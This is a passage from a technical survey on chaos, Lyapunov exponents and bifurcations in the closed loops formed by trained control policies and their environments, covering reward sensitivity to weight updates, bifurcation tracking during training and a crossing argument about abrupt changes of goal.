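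Wherever the largest exponent was positive, the sum of all the exponents was negative, so the loop shrinks volumes while it stretches the gaps between nearby states. This is typical of a chaotic attractor. A saddle can have the same combination of signs, but a run would have to stay near the saddle for all 1,000 steps to produce these results. The evidence for chaos is good on the Walker tasks, and somewhat weaker where the exponent is only 0.02 or 0.03. A positive exponent doesn't show how close any of these policies is to a bifurcation, because both the angle map and the logistic map can have one.

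Some chaotic closed loops still achieved the behavioural goal. On Pointmass and the two Cartpole tasks, the states under DreamerV3 separated but the rewards converged. The trajectories kept circling inside a high-reward region, which would count as success under a labelled trapping region. On Walker and Cheetah, the rewards separated too.

The last column of the table shows the effect of a penalty that Young and Pugeault added to DreamerV3's policy loss. DreamerV3's model makes random predictions, so it can predict several futures from the same state. The penalty is the variance across three of these futures at each step, summed over the steps. This should discourage the policy from entering situations where small differences grow.

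The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative only on Pointmass, so the penalty makes the loops less chaotic without making most of them stable. The largest drop was on Walker Stand, where the time for a gap between trajectories to double rose from about 4 steps to about 11. Average rewards stayed in roughly the same range, although on Cheetah Run they fell from 738 to 675. With noise added to every observation, the penalised policies did better than ordinary DreamerV3 on four of six tasks and about equally well on the other two. The penalty measures chaos only indirectly, because predictions can differ when the model is uncertain as well as when the real trajectories separate.

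### From diverging runs to a rough return

Young and Pugeault perturbed states, while Wang and colleagues analyse how changing the weights affects the return. The return is the discounted sum of costs or rewards, with the term at step t multiplied by γᵗ for a discount γ below 1. Chaos makes runs diverge while discounting reduces the effect of later differences, so the result depends on which happens faster.

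Suppose a weight change of size δ separates the new trajectory from the original by a distance that grows like δ·e^(λt). This distance becomes as large as the attractor after about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps.

- **Before T**, step t adds about γᵗ·δ·e^(λt) to the difference in return. If λ is below −ln γ, these terms shrink and their sum is proportional to δ. If λ is above −ln γ, they grow, and the sum is dominated by the last ones, which are about γ^T.
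- **After T**, the two runs are unrelated. Costs are bounded, so all the remaining steps together add at most a constant times γ^T.

In the first case, the return is Lipschitz continuous. Wang and colleagues state this only for small changes in the start state, but the same sum applies to small weight changes if the bound on the growth of gaps holds along the whole trajectory. In the second case, γ^T equals δ^(−ln γ/λ), so the return changes by at most a constant times that power of δ, which makes it Hölder continuous with exponent −ln γ/λ.

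For a discount of 0.99, −ln γ is about 0.01, so an exponent of λ = 0.05 gives a Hölder exponent of about 0.2. Making a weight change 1,000 times smaller reduces the bound on the change in return by a factor of only 4. For λ = 0.16, as on Walker Walk, the Hölder exponent is about 0.06 and the factor is 1.5. If the return were as rough as the bound allows, smaller training steps would do little to reduce the change in return.

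The theorem gives only an upper bound on the return's roughness, so the return could be much smoother. If every state has the same cost, for example, the return is constant however chaotic the loop is. Strictly, the roughness also applies only to infinitely long runs. Over a fixed number of steps, the return of a smooth closed loop has a slope everywhere. With λ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, though, that slope could be of order e⁵⁰, and no training step is small enough to follow it.

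The same Hölder exponent can occur without chaos, as two of Wang and colleagues' examples show. In a simplified version, the state after s is 1.051·s + w, cut off at −1 and +1, and every episode starts at 0. At w = 0 the state stays at 0. At w = 0.000001 it reaches +1 after about 217 steps, and at w = 0.000000001 after about 355. With a discount of 0.99, the steps after those times account for about 11% and 3% of the total discounted weight, so the two shares again differ by a factor of about 4.

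Here λ is 0.05 only because the start state is a repeller. A small change in w moves the repeller away from the start state, but the closed loop still has two attractors with a repeller between them, so it is topologically equivalent to the original. The return is rough only at w = 0. For it to be rough at most weights, the closed loop must have an instability that affects runs from any start state, such as chaos.

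Wang and colleagues also estimated the roughness from samples. They added random noise of size σ to the weights and measured how quickly the variance of the return fell as σ shrank. On a log-log plot of variance against σ, the slope is 2 if the return is Lipschitz and lower if it is rougher. With a discount of 0.9, the slope was 1.98 for a pendulum. For the acrobot, the two-link arm from the section on finding attractors, the estimated Hölder exponent was 0.43. A one-legged hopping robot also gave a slope far below 2.

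If the formula is exact for the acrobot, its Lyapunov exponent was about 0.24. But a jump in the return near the current weights would also lower the slope. The policies had random weights, so the experiment describes the start of training rather than the end. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) explains that returns are smoother for stochastic policies.

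### Reward that jumps between updates

For trained networks, the most detailed evidence comes from behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, recorded an expert controlling Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and trained networks on 900 of the expert's runs. The training loss fell smoothly, but the reward could change by more than half of its maximum between consecutive updates while the loss moved by less than 1% of its range.

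To examine the landscape directly, the researchers took two checkpoints, computed the gradient of the loss on two random batches of data, and moved the weights in small steps along both directions. They tested the resulting grid of about 40,000 policies around each checkpoint from the same 20 start states. The reward changed at a rate of at least 20,000 per unit of distance in weight space, against about 50 for the training loss. Because these rates have different units, their ratio means little. Comparing each quantity with its own range, as above, is fairer and leads to the same conclusion.

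Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. Other architectures, stronger regularisation and unlimited fresh data did not remove the swings. Lowering the learning rate quickly and using larger batches reduced them but slowed training. Evaluating a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights worked best. For a six-layer network, this cut the range of rewards in the middle half of training from 0.49 to 0.06, where 1 is the expert's average reward. These remedies all make the weights change less from one update to the next, so they could work even if the closed loop remained just as sensitive to weight changes.

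*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a related measure. It makes many separate single updates to the same policy, each with a different batch of data, and records the return after each one. The spread of these returns shows how much the return depends on the choice of batch. According to Young and Pugeault, Rahn and colleagues found that the return can have closely spaced discontinuities near a trained policy.

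*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) applied this measure to four simulated robots trained with PPO. The standard deviation after one update was 799 on Walker2D, 265 on HalfCheetah, 234 on Hopper and 106 on Ant. These figures can't be compared across tasks because the reward scales differ. Rahn and colleagues' remedy, which rejects updates that lead to many low returns, lowered the standard deviation on three tasks but raised it to 370 on HalfCheetah.

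Jabs and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalised the policy where that distribution had heavy tails. The spread fell by 75% to 196 on Walker2D and fell to 58 on Hopper, but it rose to 413 on HalfCheetah. Policies in recent experiments are therefore still sensitive to single updates, and no remedy tested there reduced this sensitivity on every task.

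### Cliffs and unstable loops

None of these reward swings proves that the closed loop is chaotic, because a simple unstable loop can amplify errors just as strongly. Suppose the expert's loop keeps deviations the same size and a slightly wrong copy multiplies them by 1.01 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the copy magnifies a deviation about 21,000 times, although the loop is linear and so cannot be chaotic. Block and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that there is a linear loop in which errors of relative size δ in the copied actions raise the training loss only in proportion to δ², while the loss of reward grows exponentially with episode length.

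A termination threshold alone can also make the reward sensitive to small weight changes. Walker2d episodes end when the walker falls, so a run that barely stays up and one that barely falls can have very different rewards. Block and colleagues reproduced the effect with a linear spring that "falls off a cliff" when its position drops below −0.05, and its reward swung during training as the walker's had. They saw no swings in another linear system that was close to the edge of stability but had no cliff. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) likewise warns that ending episodes early makes the return discontinuous in the weights.

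Thresholds can't explain all of these results, however. Young and Pugeault ran every episode for 1,000 steps and measured states as well as rewards, so the positive exponents they found on Walker and Cheetah must come from an instability in the motion itself. Falling doesn't end a standard HalfCheetah episode either, so the spread that Jabs and colleagues found there must have another cause.

The number of jumps also helps distinguish the explanations. With one start state and a simple unstable loop, a straight line through weight space should cross a cliff only a few times. If the motion before the fall is chaotic, the state near the threshold swings back and forth as the weights change, so the same line can cross the cliff many times. The jagged landscape around Block and colleagues' checkpoints looks more like the second case, although averaging over 20 start states also multiplies the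 crossings. Estimating the same policies' Lyapunov exponents from only the steps before a fall would be a more direct test.

The training method also affects how much weight change a policy tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large random weight changes have to be before half of 64 altered copies of a policy lose the task. On 13 simple control and grid tasks, the changes typically had to be between 2.2 and 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies as for PPO, depending on the threshold for losing the task. A plausible reason is that evolution strategies learn from altered copies of the weights, and so favour policies that still work after small weight changes. Because the measurement uses random directions, a much smaller change in a particular direction could still make a policy fail. The comparison also excludes checkpoints that hadn't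 already solved the task, which were 27% of PPO's in the last five tasks.

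## Tracking bifurcations along a training run

A weight margin describes a single policy, but training changes the weights thousands of times, and the closed loop may change type somewhere along the way. Searching for every attractor and saddle from scratch after each update would cost too much. It is cheaper to find them once and then follow them as the weights move:

1. Save checkpoints during training, and join each one to the next by a straight segment, w(θ) = (1 − θ)w₀ + θw₁, with θ running from 0 to 1.
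2. At the first checkpoint, find the attractors and saddles, including cycles, with the methods described earlier.
3. Move along the segment in small steps of θ. At each step, predict where every attractor and saddle has gone, then correct the prediction with Newton's method.
4. After each step, compute a test quantity for each type of bifurcation and check whether it has passed through zero.
5. At intervals, search the whole region again, because following known states cannot reveal new ones.

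If the checkpoints are many updates apart, the straight segment between them does not follow the path that training took. A segment can cross a bifurcation that a curved path between the same ends avoids, as with the two stable three-state controllers whose average was unstable. Storing the random seed and data order makes it possible to rerun a suspicious stretch and save every update.

### Following a resting state

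The prediction comes from the implicit function theorem. In the running example dx/dt = c + x − x³, the left-hand attractor is at −0.668 when c = 0.37 and moves at a rate of 1/(3x² − 1), or about 2.96 per unit of c. The prediction for c = 0.38 is therefore −0.638, which Newton's method corrects to −0.630. Another step of the same size, to c = 0.39, fails. The prediction is −0.577, but no resting state exists nearby, and the derivative of the velocity with respect to x is almost zero there, so the next Newton iterate lands far away.

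The step fails because the curve of resting states, c = x³ − x, turns back at c = 0.3849, where the attractor's branch meets the repeller's. Each step of pseudo-arclength continuation moves a set distance along the tangent to the curve and then solves for x and c together, so it can follow the curve through the turning point and onto the repeller's branch.

A continuation method tracking one branch does not find another that starts elsewhere. Suppose training lowers c from 0.5 to 0.3. The right-hand attractor moves from 1.19 to 1.13 and its eigenvalue from −3.26 to −2.80, and neither change suggests a bifurcation. But at c = 0.3849, a new attractor and a repeller appear near −0.577. Only a new search, with random rollouts or a Morse graph, would find them.

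### Types of bifurcation and their signals

As before, DF and J are the derivative matrices in discrete and continuous time. λᵢ and λⱼ are any two eigenvalues. The same tests apply to the multipliers of a cycle.

| Bifurcation | What happens | Quantity that reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | An attractor and a saddle meet and vanish, or appear together | det(I − DF), or det J |
| Flip (discrete time) | A resting state loses stability to motion that alternates from side to side | det(I + DF) |
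| Neimark-Sacker (discrete time) or Hopf (continuous time) | A resting state loses stability to an oscillation | Product over all pairs of λᵢλⱼ − 1, or of λᵢ + λⱼ |
| Homoclinic | A trajectory that leaves a saddle returns to the same saddle | Gap between the saddle's unstable and stable manifolds |
| Crisis | A chaotic attractor touches the edge of its basin | Distance from the attractor to that edge |

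The quantity used to detect folds also reaches zero when one resting state splits into three, as in the policy a = wx − x³. The pair product can give a false alarm, because it is also zero at a saddle with real eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, where no bifurcation occurs. ReLU policies also need a check for border collisions, which measures the distance from each resting state to the nearest kink.

Eigenvalues show that an attractor is losing stability, but not where the state goes next. Suppose a robot circles its target at constant speed and its distance r from the target follows dr/dt = μr − r³. When μ rises above 0, the robot settles into a circle of radius √μ, which is 0.1 at μ = 0.01. If instead dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵, the eigenvalues at the target are the same, but the robot spirals out to a radius of about 1 as soon as μ is positive. This large cycle appears in a fold of cycles at μ = −1/4, while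 the target is still stable, so someone tracking only the target would miss it.

A homoclinic bifurcation can occur without warning in the eigenvalues. In the plane, a cycle can grow until it touches a saddle and vanishes, while the saddle's eigenvalues hardly change. If the saddle contracts faster than it expands, the cycle's multiplier tends to 0 as the cycle approaches the saddle, so the cycle passes the hyperbolicity test by the widest margin just before it disappears. The cycle's period is a better warning sign because each lap takes longer near the saddle.

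Eigenvalues also don't reveal a trajectory joining two different saddles, as the earlier example in the plane showed. Such a connection can be detected by monitoring the gap between the trajectory leaving one saddle and the one arriving at the other, which changes sign at the connection.

In a ReLU network, the manifolds consist of straight pieces that meet at bends, so one can calculate where they cross. For two-dimensional maps, *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) tests whether the ends of a piece of the unstable manifold lie on opposite sides of a line joining two bends in the stable manifold. If they do, a formula gives the crossing point.

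A crisis also cannot be detected from the eigenvalues at resting states. The logistic map has a crisis at w = 4, where the eigenvalues at its two resting states are 4 and −2, neither near the unit circle. The quantity to monitor is 1 − w/4, the distance from the highest state one step can reach to the edge of the basin.

### When an update jumps over the bifurcation set

An optimiser moves the weights in finite steps, so it almost never lands exactly on a bifurcation. If one update takes c from 0.38 to 0.39, every resting state is hyperbolic before and after, but the number of attractors drops from two to one. Bisecting along the segment c = 0.38 + 0.01θ, testing at each point whether the left-hand attractor still exists, locates the bifurcation at θ ≈ 0.49. Ten halvings bring the error in θ below 0.001.

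One can sometimes predict a fold, because the square of the eigenvalue falls roughly linearly as the fold approaches. Between c = 0.37 and c = 0.38, the eigenvalue of the left-hand attractor goes from −0.338 to −0.190. Extrapolating its square to zero puts the fold at c = 0.3846, close to the true value of 0.3849, while extrapolating the eigenvalue itself gives 0.393.

Comparing the closed loop only before and after an update can miss bifurcations in between. If c goes from −0.5 to 0.5 in one step, the closed loops at the two values each have a single attractor and are topologically equivalent. But the segment between those values crosses two folds, and the attractor has moved from −1.19 to +1.19.

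The policy at the crossing point never ran during training, so finding it doesn't show that the bifurcation influenced the optimiser. To test for that influence, we need to compare the position of the crossing with changes in the loss.

### A recurrent policy learning to stop a mass

Ger and Barak make this comparison for a policy acting in an environment, in their sliding-mass experiment. Their 100-unit tanh network observes only the position of the mass. Each episode starts from a random position and velocity between −2 and 2 and lasts 50 steps. The loss is the average of position² + velocity². They train the network with plain gradient descent, capping the length of each gradient at 1.

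The joint matrix for the mass and the network is

P = [[A, Bzᵀ], [mCA, W]],

where A moves the mass, B adds the action to its velocity and C picks out its position. The vectors m and z are the network's input and output weights, and W contains its recurrent weights. Since tanh has slope 1 at 0, P is also the derivative matrix of the nonlinear closed loop at the target. Its eigenvalues therefore give the hyperbolicity test there at every point in training.

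Training went through three stages. In the first, the loss fell quickly as the network learned to push against the position, while the recurrent weights hardly changed. Without the recurrent weights, the action is σ times the position, where σ = zᵀm. When σ is negative, this is the unstable position-only policy from the first section, with k = −σ. Positive values are also unstable and give a much higher loss, because one eigenvalue is then 1 + √σ. Over 50 steps, σ = 0.01 multiplies deviations by about 117, compared with 1.28 for σ = −0.01. Networks that started with different values of σ all finished this stage with a small negative σ.

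The loss then reached a plateau, because stopping the mass requires an estimate of its velocity. A minimal policy can get one by remembering a single earlier position, with

action = −0.5·(current position) + d·(previous position).

At d = 0, the dominant eigenvalues are a complex pair of magnitude 1.22. As d increases, the pair enters the unit circle at about d = 0.293, and the loop stays stable until d = 0.5, where a real eigenvalue reaches 1. Training has to produce a similar memory from the network's recurrent weights.

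In the experiment, the dominant eigenvalue pair zigzagged towards the unit circle. Ger and Barak attribute this to a trade-off within each episode, in which pushing harder against the position reduces the error in the first few steps but makes later oscillations grow faster. They modelled the trade-off with a weighted sum of two losses, the error after three steps and the long-run growth rate. Minimising only the first moved the pair away from the circle, minimising only the second moved it straight inwards, and minimising a mixture reproduced the observed path. As the model predicted, training on short episodes moved the pair outwards and training on long ones moved it inwards.

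The plateau ended when the complex pair entered the unit circle. The mass now reached the target after oscillating for a long time. Ger and Barak call this a "stability phase transition". In the terms used here, it is a Neimark-Sacker crossing in reverse. P describes only small deviations, so it doesn't show whether the crossing removed an attracting cycle around the target or created an unstable one.

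In the third stage the loss dropped again, and the mass came to rest quickly without oscillating. The dominant pair moved further inside the circle while a real eigenvalue grew. The system remained stable throughout this stage, so even in this experiment the loss sometimes fell without the system crossing into or out of stability.

The plateau depends on both the optimiser and the closed loop. With Adam, which averages recent gradients, the zigzag disappeared and plateaus were typically shorter. Penalising large actions did not remove the plateau, and the three stages also appeared in a continuous-time version of the network.

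### The same network trained without the mass

Ger and Barak gave a second network the same architecture and initial weights, but trained it to copy an already trained teacher's outputs in response to random inputs. Its actions never affected what it observed. To compare the two networks, they approximated each policy using two gains, one on position and one on velocity. These gains are the axes of the plane that contains the stable triangle. Both networks started and finished in similar parts of this plane, but their paths separated at the end of the first stage.

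The copying network's test loss on the mass rose to a sharp peak before it fell. Ger and Barak suggest that the network's output weights grew too much early on because its training loss did not penalise long-run instability. The test loss eventually fell by about four orders of magnitude, while the training loss fell by only about one. A training curve from imitation can therefore fail to show most of what happens to the closed loop. The two-gain fit is approximate, since it is exact only for a linear network whose joint motion is effectively two-dimensional.

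### A motor-control task

Ger and Barak also trained networks, in 30-second episodes, to move a cursor along a two-dimensional target path made up of four sine waves, with frequencies from 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second. The loss fell in steps, and at each drop the network learned to track the next higher frequency. While it was learning the second frequency, it temporarily got worse at tracking the first. A network trained by imitation again had a peak in its closed-loop loss.

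People learning the same task with mirror-reversed controls also took longer to learn the higher frequencies. This similarity in the order of learning does not show that the underlying dynamics are the same.

The evidence for bifurcations is weaker here than in the sliding-mass task. Ger and Barak show how the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights W changed at each step, but W alone does not determine the stability of the joint system. A stable controller can also learn to track another frequency without changing its topological type. If the state includes the target's motion, the hyperbolicity test has to leave out the eigenvalues that a steady sine wave contributes on the unit circle, because no policy can move them.

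### Loss jumps from Doya to Eisenmann

Most research on bifurcations during training concerns recurrent networks without an environment. Their outputs do not affect their inputs, so the hidden state is the full state of the system. The results can suggest what to look for in a policy, but the tests must use the joint state of the policy and its environment.

Kenji Doya showed in 1992 that even a network with a single unit can pass through folds as it learns. His example has a recurrent weight of 5 and an adjustable bias b. With σ now standing for the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the rule is

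next x = 5σ(x) + b.

This map has folds at b ≈ −2.66 and b ≈ −2.34, and two attractors for any b in between. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Doya pointed out that such a bifurcation can make the loss jump and can make the desired output unreachable. No value of b gives this map an attractor between −0.96 and +0.96, so adjusting b cannot make the unit settle at 0.

Doya also conjectured that crossing a bifurcation makes the gradients explode. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the same unit to show that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The gradients may not explode if the state is heading for an attractor that the bifurcation leaves intact, and they can explode without a bifurcation if a basin boundary moves past the current state. At b = −2.5, for example, the boundary is at x =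 0. A unit that starts there ends near +1.78 if b is slightly higher and near −1.78 if it is slightly lower, although the nearest fold is 0.16 away in b. After 50 steps, the derivative of the state with respect to b is about 280,000.

Such derivatives create steep walls in the loss, where a single gradient step can move the weights far away. Pascanu and colleagues proposed capping the length of the gradient, as Ger and Barak later did. The cap limits the size of the step, but the weights can still cross a bifurcation.

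In *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance but did not find one. At each training epoch, they fed a network a constant input, discarded the early steps and plotted the values it kept visiting. When an LSTM was trained to generate sine waves, its resting state lost stability partway through training in a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, and a cycle appeared. An LSTM constrained to remain contracting could not undergo this bifurcation, and its final error was about 100 times as large. A third network, whose recurrent matrix was constrained to be orthogonal, learned the sine waves without that bifurcation.

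They also trained an LSTM to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. Its diagrams included periodic and chaotic attractors, depending on the initial state and the input, but its training curve was very smooth. The type of bifurcation could explain some of these results, because when a cycle grows gradually from a resting state, the output changes continuously and the loss need not jump. The feedback can also differ between training and testing. The language model received the correct previous word during training, but in some of the diagrams it received its own prediction.

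### Two theorems about gradients

Eisenmann and colleagues studied networks that combine linear terms with ReLU units:

next z = Az + W·max(0, z) + h.

Here A is a diagonal matrix, W contains the connections between units and h is a vector of biases. Their first theorem concerns a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, in which a resting state or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. They prove that the loss gradient then tends to infinity for trajectories starting anywhere in the attractor's basin.

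A single unit shows the mechanism if its next state is az + 0.1 whenever its current state z is positive. The attractor is at 0.1/(1 − a), which equals 1, 10 and 100 for a = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The derivative of that position with respect to a is 0.1/(1 − a)², which equals 10, 1,000 and 100,000 for the same values of a. Over a fixed number of steps, the derivative of the state stays finite as a approaches 1, so the theorem matters most for runs long enough to approach the attractor.

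The second theorem is that the gradient tends to zero when a stable resting state or cycle undergoes a border collision. This cannot hold for every parameter without some further condition. In the earlier example with slopes 1.5 and 0.5 on the two sides of the kink, the attractor is at 2ν and vanishes at ν = 0. The derivative of its position with respect to the right-hand slope is 4ν, which tends to 0. But its derivative with respect to the bias ν is always 2, so the gradient of a squared error with respect to ν is generally nonzero there. The theorem is still a useful warning that some weights can receive almost no gradient just before an attractor disappears.

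### Finding cycles with SCYFI

Eisenmann and colleagues developed SCYFI, an algorithm that searches for resting states and cycles, to locate bifurcations in these networks. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network is linear within each on-off pattern. SCYFI picks a pattern for every state in a possible cycle and solves the resulting linear equations. If the solution has the same patterns, it is a real cycle of the network. Otherwise, SCYFI tries the solution's patterns next, and restarts from random patterns if it makes no progress.

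The earlier map has slope 0.5 to the left of 0, slope −3.5 to the right and a bias of 0.1. To look for a cycle of three states, we first guess that all three are on the left. The equations then put each of them at 0.2, which is on the right, so the guess fails. Guessing that all three are on the right gives 0.022 each time, which is a resting state. The guess right-left-left gives the attracting cycle found earlier. Right-right-left gives another cycle, at about 0.005, 0.083 and −0.190. Deviations from this second cycle grow by a factor of about 6 per lap, so a rollout would almost never show it.

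With M units and a cycle of k states, there are 2^(Mk) combinations of patterns. In tests with two units, the number of combinations SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew only linearly with k. SCYFI will almost surely find a given cycle if it restarts often enough, but a limited search can miss it. Running SCYFI on a grid of weights locates the bifurcation curves, which pass between neighbouring grid points wherever a cycle appears, disappears or changes stability from one point to the next.

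In one experiment, Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a cycle of 16 states, allowing only two parameters to change. The bifurcation curves from SCYFI coincided with cliffs in the loss. In two training runs from different starting points, the loss jumped when the parameters crossed one of these curves.

A larger network, with 272 parameters and 20 hidden units, learned the voltage spikes of a rodent neuron. It eventually reproduced them with a stable cycle of 39 states. An exhaustive search for this cycle would have to consider 2^780 combinations. The training loss jumped sharply several times, and Eisenmann and colleagues traced one jump to a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. The network was already producing realistic spikes before this bifurcation, but afterwards its state diverged to minus infinity.

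These experiments are good evidence that bifurcations cause some loss jumps in ReLU networks. Ribeiro and colleagues' results don't contradict this, since they used other architectures and found attractors differently. For a policy, SCYFI would have to search the joint system of policy and environment, so the environment must be piecewise linear too. The sliding mass would meet this condition, but most simulated robots would not.

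### Avoiding bifurcations with teacher forcing

During training, generalised teacher forcing replaces the network's state z with (1 − α)z + αd before each time step, where d is a state inferred from the data. This multiplies any deviation in z by 1 − α before the network's update rule acts on it.

Let r = ‖A‖ + ‖W‖, which bounds how much the network can stretch a deviation in one step. If r is greater than 1, choosing α above 1 − 1/r makes (1 − α)r less than 1. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that this prevents degenerate transcritical bifurcations and the gradient explosions they cause. If r is 1.25, for instance, any α between 0.2 and 1 is enough. In a demonstration with a 10-unit network learning a cycle, α = 0.1 gave a smooth loss curve, while training without forcing produced several sharp jumps.

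The proof applies to the network under forcing. When the forcing stops, the same weights produce different dynamics, which need a separate check. A policy that learns by trial and error also has no recorded trajectory to supply d. A policy that imitates an expert has one, but it could have the same problem as Ger and Barak's copying network, which was never tested during training in the loop it would later form with the mass.

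### Slow regions before a sudden drop

A sudden improvement can also occur without a bifurcation. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) trained 40-unit networks on a delayed-addition task. The network receives a stream of random numbers and a second input that marks two of them, and it must output the sum of those two at the end. In one run, accuracy stayed low for 120 epochs and then rose abruptly. Just before the rise, the network's slow points, where the hidden state barely moves, rearranged within a few epochs. Haputhanthri and colleagues call this geometric restructuring.

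A slow point can store a number almost as well as a resting state. If the stored value drifts by 0.001 per step, it changes by only 0.04 over 40 steps.

To tell slow points from true resting states, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 100 simplified networks in which a single number carries the memory. Every resting state of such a network can be found from a formula for how that number changes. Of the 97 networks that learned the task, about a fifth had only one resting state throughout the transition, and so reached high accuracy without a bifurcation. These networks held the memory in a region where the stored number changed very slowly. Across training, accuracy rose with the width of this region but showed no clear relation to the number of resting states. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) models this kind of abrupt learning through a temporary slowdown in the network's dynamics.

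The average number of resting states jumped when learning sped up, so bifurcations were still common. But the slow region seems to have been what the task required, since networks that started with a hand-built set of slow units skipped the plateau. In another task, the network had to decide which of two inputs had delivered more pulses. None of 20 strongly connected networks learned it under ordinary training, but 14 of 20 did when training penalized fast changes in half of the units.

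These were memory tasks with no environment, so they do not show how often policies improve in this way. They do show that a drop in the loss is not enough to identify a bifurcation, and that the loss may change only slightly when the dynamics change. In one run, a small spike in the loss at epoch 800 left accuracy unchanged, but a second arm of slow points appeared and the weights shifted permanently. The network learned the task only about 1,700 epochs later. Searching the state space again only after accuracy improved would have missed the change at epoch 800.

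## Whether an abrupt change of goal requires a bifurcation

An abrupt change of goal does not always require a bifurcation. Even in the running example, the robot can settle at −1 before an update and at +1 after it without the closed loop going through a bifurcation on the way. A sudden change of goal still looks like better evidence of a bifurcation than a sudden drop in the loss, which turned out to be poor evidence, because a bifurcation alters the pattern of motion and the attractors are part of that pattern. We can prove part of the claim that such a change requires a bifurcation.

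### The crossing argument

Suppose a continuous path of weights w(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1, never meets the bifurcation set. Then all the closed loops on the path are topologically equivalent:

1. By the definition of the bifurcation set, every weight vector outside it has a ball around it in which all closed loops are equivalent to its own.
2. Let θ* be the furthest point on the path such that every closed loop before it is equivalent to the first one. By step 1, θ* is greater than 0.
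3. The weight vector w(θ*) also has such a ball, and the path is continuous, so the weights just before and just after θ* lie inside it. Those just before θ* are equivalent to the first closed loop, so the whole ball is.
4. If θ* were less than 1, the equivalence would continue past θ*, which contradicts step 2. So θ* = 1, and the ball around w(1) shows that the last closed loop is equivalent too.

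Therefore, if the closed loops at two checkpoints are not equivalent, every continuous path between the checkpoints meets the bifurcation set. The proof uses no derivatives, so it also covers ReLU policies and grid worlds.

Topological type does not determine where an attractor lies, as the example of the robots at the charger and the stairs showed, so ruling out a jump in position needs a separate argument. Suppose w₀ is outside the bifurcation set and its closed loop has N attractors, each a hyperbolic resting state or cycle. By the implicit function theorem, each of them continues to nearby weights as an attractor close to the old one. The nearby closed loops are equivalent to the one at w₀, so they also have exactly N attractors, and these continued attractors are the only ones. Therefore no attractor appears, vanishes or jumps near w₀. It follows that if one does so at a weight where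 all the attractors are hyperbolic, that weight is in the bifurcation set.

The two arguments rest on the following assumptions, of which the last two matter only for the positions of attractors:

- The weights trace a continuous path. Joining successive updates by straight segments guarantees this.
- The environment and the state space stay the same. If a curriculum makes the task harder halfway through training, the closed loop changes without any change in the weights.
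- The weights stay fixed while the state settles.
- Near each attractor, the closed loop and its first derivatives vary continuously with the state and the weights.
- There are finitely many attractors, and all of them are hyperbolic resting states or cycles.

None of this mentions start states. A behavioural goal depends on them, and that is where the original claim fails.

### The running example as c rises

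The table below shows how the resting states of dx/dt = c + x − x³ move as c rises from 0. The last column assumes start states spread evenly between −1 and +1.

| c | Left attractor | Repeller | Right attractor | Share of starts that end on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.946 | −0.101 | 1.047 | 55% |
| 0.192 | −0.885 | −0.2 | 1.085 | 60% |
| 0.3 | −0.787 | −0.339 | 1.125 | 67% |
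| 0.38 | −0.630 | −0.523 | 1.153 | 76% |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.160 | 100% |

The original claim holds for a policy that starts at −1. As c increases, its goal drifts from −1 towards −0.577, then jumps to 1.155 at c = 0.3849, where the left attractor meets the repeller and vanishes. At that weight, the state −0.577 attracts only from the left, so it isn't an attractor. The one remaining attractor is hyperbolic, but slightly smaller values of c give two attractors, so by the second argument this weight is in the bifurcation set.

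If the start state is −0.2 instead, the repeller reaches it at c = 0.192. Just below that value, the start state is to the left of the repeller and the trajectory ends near −0.885. Just above it, the start state is to the right and the trajectory ends near 1.085. The goal jumps by almost 2, but all three resting states remain hyperbolic, and the closed loops for all c from 0.19 to 0.194 are topologically equivalent.

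In both switches, the trajectory at exactly the switching weight fails to converge to a hyperbolic attractor. At c = 0.192 it stays on the repeller, and at c = 0.3849 it converges to the half-attracting state at −0.577. The same is true of any abrupt change of goal. Suppose that, at weights w₀, the trajectory from a start state s converges to a hyperbolic attractor. After some finite time it is inside a small trapping region around that attractor. A small enough weight change moves the trajectory only slightly over that time, so the new trajectory also enters the region and converges to the slightly shifted attractor. The goal reached from s therefore cannot jump at w₀.

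### One start state and a spread of start states

If the start states are spread out, a moving basin boundary passes them one at a time. For the evenly spread starts in the table, the share that ends on the right is 59.9% at c = 0.19 and 60.1% at c = 0.194, so it does not jump at c = 0.192. At the fold, the share jumps from 79% to 100% because all the starts to the left of −0.577 switch together.

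Suppose that at weights w₀ all start states, apart from a set of probability zero, converge to one of finitely many hyperbolic attractors. Each of these start states gets close to its attractor in finite time, so it keeps its goal under a small enough weight change. The probability that a start state switches goals therefore shrinks to zero with the size of the change, and the share of start states that reaches each attractor is continuous at w₀. The shares can jump only at weights where a positive share of start states fails to converge to a hyperbolic attractor.

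The condition at w₀ is necessary. In an example by Fisher and Hiskens, the edge of a basin jumps from −1.5 to −3. Every start state between those two values changes its outcome without ever lying on the basin's boundary, and the share of start states in the basin jumps.

In practice a continuous change can still look like a jump. If the start states lie between −0.21 and −0.19, the share that ends on the right goes from 0 to 100% as c rises from 0.183 to 0.201, and one update of size 0.02 could cover that whole interval. In grid worlds the share can change discontinuously, because each start cell has positive probability. In the five-cell corridor from the section on discrete actions, the goal of a robot starting in the middle cell switched from one end to the other at w = 3, a weight outside the bifurcation set.

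### Attractors that move fast or change places

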